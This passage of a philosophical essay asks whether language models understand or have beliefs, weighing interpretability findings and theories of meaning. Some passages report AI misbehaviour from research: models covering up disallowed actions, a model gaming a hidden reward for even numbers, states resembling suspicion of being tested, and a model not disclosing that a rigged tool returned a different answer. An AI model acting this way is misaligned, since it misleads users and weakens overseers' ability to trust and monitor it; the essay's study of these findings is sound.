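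A proof that passes the Lean proof checker doesn't reveal the internal structure of the model that wrote it. Lean checks whether each step follows from the ones before it, not how the model arrived at it. A system can also make many attempts and keep only those that pass. If someone deleted every route with an illegal turn from the output of a network that generates taxi routes, the remaining routes would suggest that the network had an accurate map of the streets, even if it didn't. A model that writes out its reasoning may also keep much of a proof's structure in the text, which it can reread, instead of in its activation vectors, just as a person doing long multiplication on paper doesn't have to hold the whole calculation in mind.

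Success in mathematics also isn't straightforward evidence that a model's representations are about things in the world. Lean checks a proof only against definitions and rules of inference. A model could be very good at writing proofs even if its internal states for "Kraków" tracked only how people use the name.

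## What understanding and intentionality require beyond representation

Even if the sceptics are wrong about reference, and a model's internal state for "Kraków" is about the city, the model may not understand anything about Kraków. A rat's place cells may be about the corners and tunnels of a maze, but the rat doesn't understand the maze the way its designer does.

### Concepts, facts and principles

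In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from an idea widely supported among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the system connects, and match each kind with a mechanism that researchers can look for inside a model.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. It does this through a feature, which in this field usually means a direction in activation space. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model received a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", text in another language or a photograph. The direction didn't stand for bridges in general, because only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest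 responses. When the researchers held the response at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that works like a concept. The photographs are better evidence for this than the strange answer. Turning up a direction that stood only for the bridge's name might also make a model talk about the bridge, but that direction would have no name to respond to in a photograph. A text-only model can't provide this kind of evidence.

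How models can represent so many features is less certain. Beckmann and Queloz think the directions overlap, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. The blogger thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now disputes this and thinks most neurons in large language models each represent one central concept. Conceptual understanding would be possible on either account.

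State-of-the-world understanding connects different things that happen to be connected in the world, such as Marie Curie and physics. In a language model, these connections come mainly from the small network that follows self-attention in each layer. When this network receives a vector that points strongly in the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, it adds the directions for associated facts, such as being in San Francisco and having opened in 1937.

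Training fixes these facts, but a model can also track changing ones, as the Othello network does with the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues measured how much each square affected the network's choice of move. Only the squares that made the move legal mattered in a network trained on random games, but distant squares also mattered in one trained on championship games, as they do for expert players. Beckmann and Queloz regard this sensitivity to the whole position as a mark of understanding. They also note that the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when shortcuts probably work well enough.

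Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. A good example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 whenever the total was 113 or more, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

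The network had learned to add angles. It placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock, and gave each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score based on

cos(360° × k(a + b − c) / 113),

where k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. It combined the scores for five values of k, but two are enough to show why it needs more than one:

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 40 | Total |
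|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The slow circle hardly separates 13 from 12. The fast circle separates them easily but gives 30 almost the maximum score, and only the correct answer gets the maximum on both. Training also penalised large parameters, which gradually removed the memorised sums once they were no longer necessary.

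Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, since it replaces many separate facts with a principle that covers new cases. But a pocket calculator also applies a compact rule to sums it has never done, and hardly anyone thinks a calculator understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network found its rule by itself. That is impressive, but it isn't obvious why the way the network got its rule should affect what it understands now. The network also can't apply its rule to anything else, whereas someone who understood the rule could use the same idea to work out what day of the week it will be in 100 days.

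They partly allow for this by distinguishing crystallised understanding, which applies principles learned in training, from fluid understanding, which finds new principles for new kinds of problems. They took language models' trouble with visual puzzles about unfamiliar rules as a sign that the models were weaker at fluid understanding. Models have since proved conjectures that were open at the time, and it is hard to see how they could have done so with crystallised understanding alone.

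### Many mechanisms at once

A model that contains a general rule doesn't always use it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates that the total is around 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95. The model combines these results to get 95.

Some of these mechanisms are worse than others, and a bad one can outweigh a good one. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that evaluates syllogisms by their logical form. Yet the models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

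Merullo and colleagues tried to separate a model's general mechanisms from its narrow ones. A small change to a parameter that matters for many inputs sharply raises the average prediction error, while a small change to one that matters for only a few inputs barely affects it. When they removed the components that matter for only a few inputs, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and recall facts, but its ability to reason was roughly unchanged.

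People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that we can override them and that we try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. They argue that models do neither, so a model's success doesn't justify the trust we would give to someone whose answers came from a single principle.

This contrast with people may be exaggerated. People are also more likely to reject a valid argument when its conclusion is absurd, and someone adding in her head may well combine a rough estimate with the last digit. Searching for a few principles is more typical of science than of most everyday thinking. But the warning about trust doesn't depend on the contrast. If a rule and a shortcut can both produce the right answer, a model might understand one sum and get the next one right without understanding it.

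### Beliefs and goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think having these requires both representations of the world and dispositions to act on those representations.

On representation, they argue that models meet conditions from several leading theories. The models' internal states carry information about the world, and changing those states changes the output. The states also take part in recognisably human reasoning, mirror the structure of colours and directions, and were produced by training, which is a process of selection. If models meet all five conditions, a defender doesn't need to know which theory is right. The theories compete, however, so the conditions aren't five independent reasons to accept any one of them.

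Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. We explain why someone took an umbrella by saying that she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. A chatbot acts mostly by producing text, so the question is whether its text is consistent enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. A chatbot that argues for a policy with one user and against it with another doesn't seem to have a goal regarding the policy. Goldstein and Levinstein find signs of planning in how models play games, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. More recent behaviour may strengthen the case: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which a goal would naturally explain. This isn't decisive either, because a model might be imitating cover-ups described in its training data.

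In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes looking for these states inside the model. He starts from propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Identifying them requires finding the proposition as well as the active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires finding the model's attitude to the proposition, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

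The same gap exists when a model represents where cities are. Suppose a researcher reads Kraków's position from a model's activation vector and finds it north of Warsaw, when it is actually south. The model might have the geography wrong, but it might also be following a story set in an imaginary Poland or keeping track of a user's mistake. The coordinates are the same in each case, so the researcher has to find out how the rest of the model uses them to tell which case it is.

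Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. He compares this to David Lewis's problem of how to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, wants and means by his words, given every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson had set a harder version, in which the interpreter knows only how the person behaves. Researchers who study language models are closer to Lewis's position, since they can measure everything inside the model. But activation vectors would give them only part of the log, because Chalmers locates a network's active thoughts in its activations and the beliefs it isn't currently using in its parameters.

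He also widens the category to "generalised" propositional attitudes, which include map-like states that can be right or wrong about the world without containing anything like a sentence. These attitudes don't require a mind, so researchers can look for them without first settling whether AI systems have minds. But a thermostat plausibly has them too, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. If a model has attitudes in this sense, we learn little from that about whether it understands anything.

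### Translating activations into text

The closest thing so far to a thought logger is a tool that describes activation vectors in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, V, turns an activation vector h into a written description. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average of

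‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original vector and the recovered one. The finished tools recover 60–80% of the variation among vectors.

This measure rewards descriptions that preserve information, but it doesn't require their words to have their usual meanings. If V swapped "Paris" and "Warsaw" throughout its descriptions and R learned to undo the swap, the recovered vectors would be just as accurate. As in Putnam's permutation argument, something outside the measure has to exclude the swap. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model had read, then penalised V for drifting too far in its use of words. This appears to have worked. Translating the descriptions into French made the recovered vectors only slightly less accurate, so R wasn't relying on a private code.

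They also checked whether the model uses what the descriptions report. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, used R to convert both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's vector. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

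A second experiment is more informative because the edit didn't contain the new answer. A user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the model's vector accordingly, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check such claims by reading the text, but they can't do the same for claims about what the model thinks because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows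 independently which thoughts an activation encodes.

This matters most when a description indicates that the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often in test scenarios than in real use, and less often after they made the scenarios more realistic. These results show that the tool detects a state that varies as a suspicion would, but not that the state is a suspicion. The researchers acknowledge that the model's true belief is unobservable.

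Researchers can therefore use the tool to find out what information a vector carries and, with edits, whether the model uses it. But this takes for granted what the words in the descriptions mean. If "Kraków" appears in a description, the vector carries information that English speakers would express using that name. The name would appear whether the vector was about the city or about how people use its name. Words like "suspects" raise a similar problem, because V learned from people to describe states in terms of attitudes.

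Safety work may not need to answer these questions, because a monitor that predicts a cover-up is useful whether it has detected an intention or only something that works like one. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to research that can improve safety now or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already uses it in monitoring, though the team doesn't yet consider it reliable enough to be the main defence.

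### The right causal powers

Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, would consider evidence like this irrelevant because it concerns only the program. He thought that brains produce intentionality through their biological causal powers, as leaves produce sugar through photosynthesis. Even a perfect computer simulation of a leaf makes no sugar. If he is right, a model's geometry could reproduce every relation among a person's thoughts without the model thinking about anything.

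The best reply is that simulating a process sometimes carries it out, as when a simulated calculator really does calculate. Searle's example of a simulated storm, which isn't wet, helps him only if understanding is more like getting wet than like calculating, which is the point in dispute. He also never identified the causal powers that he said brains have and computers lack, and he accepted that materials other than brain tissue might have them. Without knowing what these powers are, we can't test a model for them. We credit other people with them because their brains resemble ours. Models lack that resemblance, which is a reason to doubt that they have intentionality but doesn't establish that they lack it.

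### Conscious experience

Consciousness is one candidate for the missing power. On some theories, all original intentionality comes from conscious experience. Supporters of these theories can use Putnam's and Quine's arguments, which suggest that everything a speaker says and does fits more than one interpretation. Yet when you think about Warsaw, it is obvious to you that you aren't thinking about Paris. If behaviour and physical structure don't settle which city you are thinking about, something else must, and your experience of the thought seems to do so. A model without experience would then have no original intentionality, whatever its geometry or training.

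Opponents can point to states that have content although nobody is experiencing them. As Chalmers notes, you believe that Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep. Supporters usually answer that such a belief gets its content from conscious thoughts, such as the one you would have if someone woke you and asked. Twin Earth is harder for them. Two people could have exactly the same experience when they think about "water" while one thinks about H₂O and the other about XYZ. So experience can't determine reference by itself, even if it contributes to some other part of content.

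Goldstein and Levinstein largely set these theories aside, because it is hard to tell whether an AI system could have the experiences they require. Anyone who accepts such a theory has to decide whether a model is conscious before deciding whether its states are about anything, and a map of cities in its activation vectors won't help with the first question. Theories based on information, structure or function don't require consciousness, so they allow that a model could have states about Kraków without feeling anything.

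Whether a model has moral status is a further question, because a state that represents a city doesn't by itself give us reason to think we could harm the system. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that we can harm a being by frustrating its desires, though they add that consciousness may also be necessary. On that view, evidence that a model has goals of its own would matter morally in a way that evidence about its geometry doesn't.

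### Giving and asking for reasons

Piantadosi and Hill held that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and those relations might exist inside a single system. The philosopher Robert Brandom also explains meaning through inference, but in terms of speakers' obligations to each other. If you assert that Kraków is south of Warsaw, you commit yourself to what follows from that claim, such as that Warsaw isn't south of Kraków. Others may ask for your reasons, and you are entitled to the claim only if you can defend it or rely on someone who can. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, as players keep score in a game.

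*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) uses this account to argue that only the human side of a conversation with a chatbot has participants. People decide whether the model's output is correct, whether it counts as a reason, and who is responsible if it is false. A chatbot may apologise and withdraw a claim, but it has no standing to lose. A commitment is a position in a social practice, not an ability, so improving the model wouldn't change this, just as kicking a ball well wouldn't let a spectator score in a football match.

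One reply, which Beckmann and Queloz mention, is that using a concept correctly or incorrectly requires only that others can assess the use, and people assess what models write all the time. Another reply is based on how children join the practice. They say things long before they can defend them, and adults treat them as speakers until they become full participants. People might one day give some AI systems a similar position, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so, but the systems wouldn't gain that position through their internal geometry.

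The objection also applies to animals. If all content depends on exchanging reasons, a rat's internal map can't be wrong about where a wall is. Some inferentialists are prepared to accept that. Anyone who isn't has reason to think that Brandom's account explains what it takes to make a claim, but not what it takes for an internal state to be about something.

### Statements without their evidence

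A related objection concerns evidence rather than social standing. Someone who understands a claim usually has some idea of what supports it and what would count against it. Pre-training changes a model's parameters without recording which text caused each change, so a fact from an atlas and an invention from a novel can leave the same kind of trace. When the model later asserts something, it may be unable to trace the claim back to the evidence. This would explain why models can state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Fenoglio describes these hallucinations as fluent text without entitlement, and denies that they are failures of reasoning.

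Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a model lost this connection even though it had been given the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that researchers had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. Its internal states suggest that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and went back to that result. A user would have wrongly believed that the answer came from the tool.

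In defence of models, people forget their sources too. Most of us know that Warsaw is the capital of Poland but couldn't say where we learned it. Some models also have internal features that track how familiar a person or place is, which could help them detect when they are guessing. A model can also answer from a document that a user supplies instead of from memory. Merullo and colleagues' experiment suggests that this ability is partly separate, because removing the narrow components harmed it much less than it harmed answering from memory. The objection is therefore strongest for facts that a model recalls from training. A user can check other answers against the supplied document, but the rigged tool shows that the model may still have taken them from somewhere else.

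### Structure as one kind of understanding

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, deny that understanding is a single thing, whereas the objections so far treat it as something a model has or lacks. Someone may understand the word "door" by using it properly in sentences, by pointing to a door, or by opening one when a person with a heavy box calls out "Door!" A person can do the first two and still not realize that the call is a request. Sahlgren and Carlsson call the ability to use words properly in sentences structural understanding. They say language models are built to acquire it, and they see no theoretical reason why it shouldn't count as real understanding.

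Sahlgren and Carlsson use this to answer Bender and Koller, who define understanding as working out what a speaker intends. A simple scripted program that books restaurant tables can classify its callers' intentions. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that, by that definition, it would understand language better than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading comprehension tests. They also change the octopus story, suggesting that if the octopus had tapped the transatlantic internet cable for 20 years, instead of listening to two islanders, it might well have had useful advice about fighting off a bear, though they accept that it still couldn't recognise one.

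This is a convincing argument against demanding every kind of understanding at once. We don't deny that a blind person understands the word "red", or that someone who can't do a backflip understands what one is. The argument also explains why people who agree about all the experiments can disagree about whether models understand.

But distinguishing kinds of understanding doesn't settle which of them involve states that are about the world. Sahlgren and Carlsson write that a text-only model's understanding doesn't extend beyond the language system, although they also think such a model learns about the world by reading. If the first claim is right, a model could understand the word "Kraków" in the structural sense without having any state about the city.
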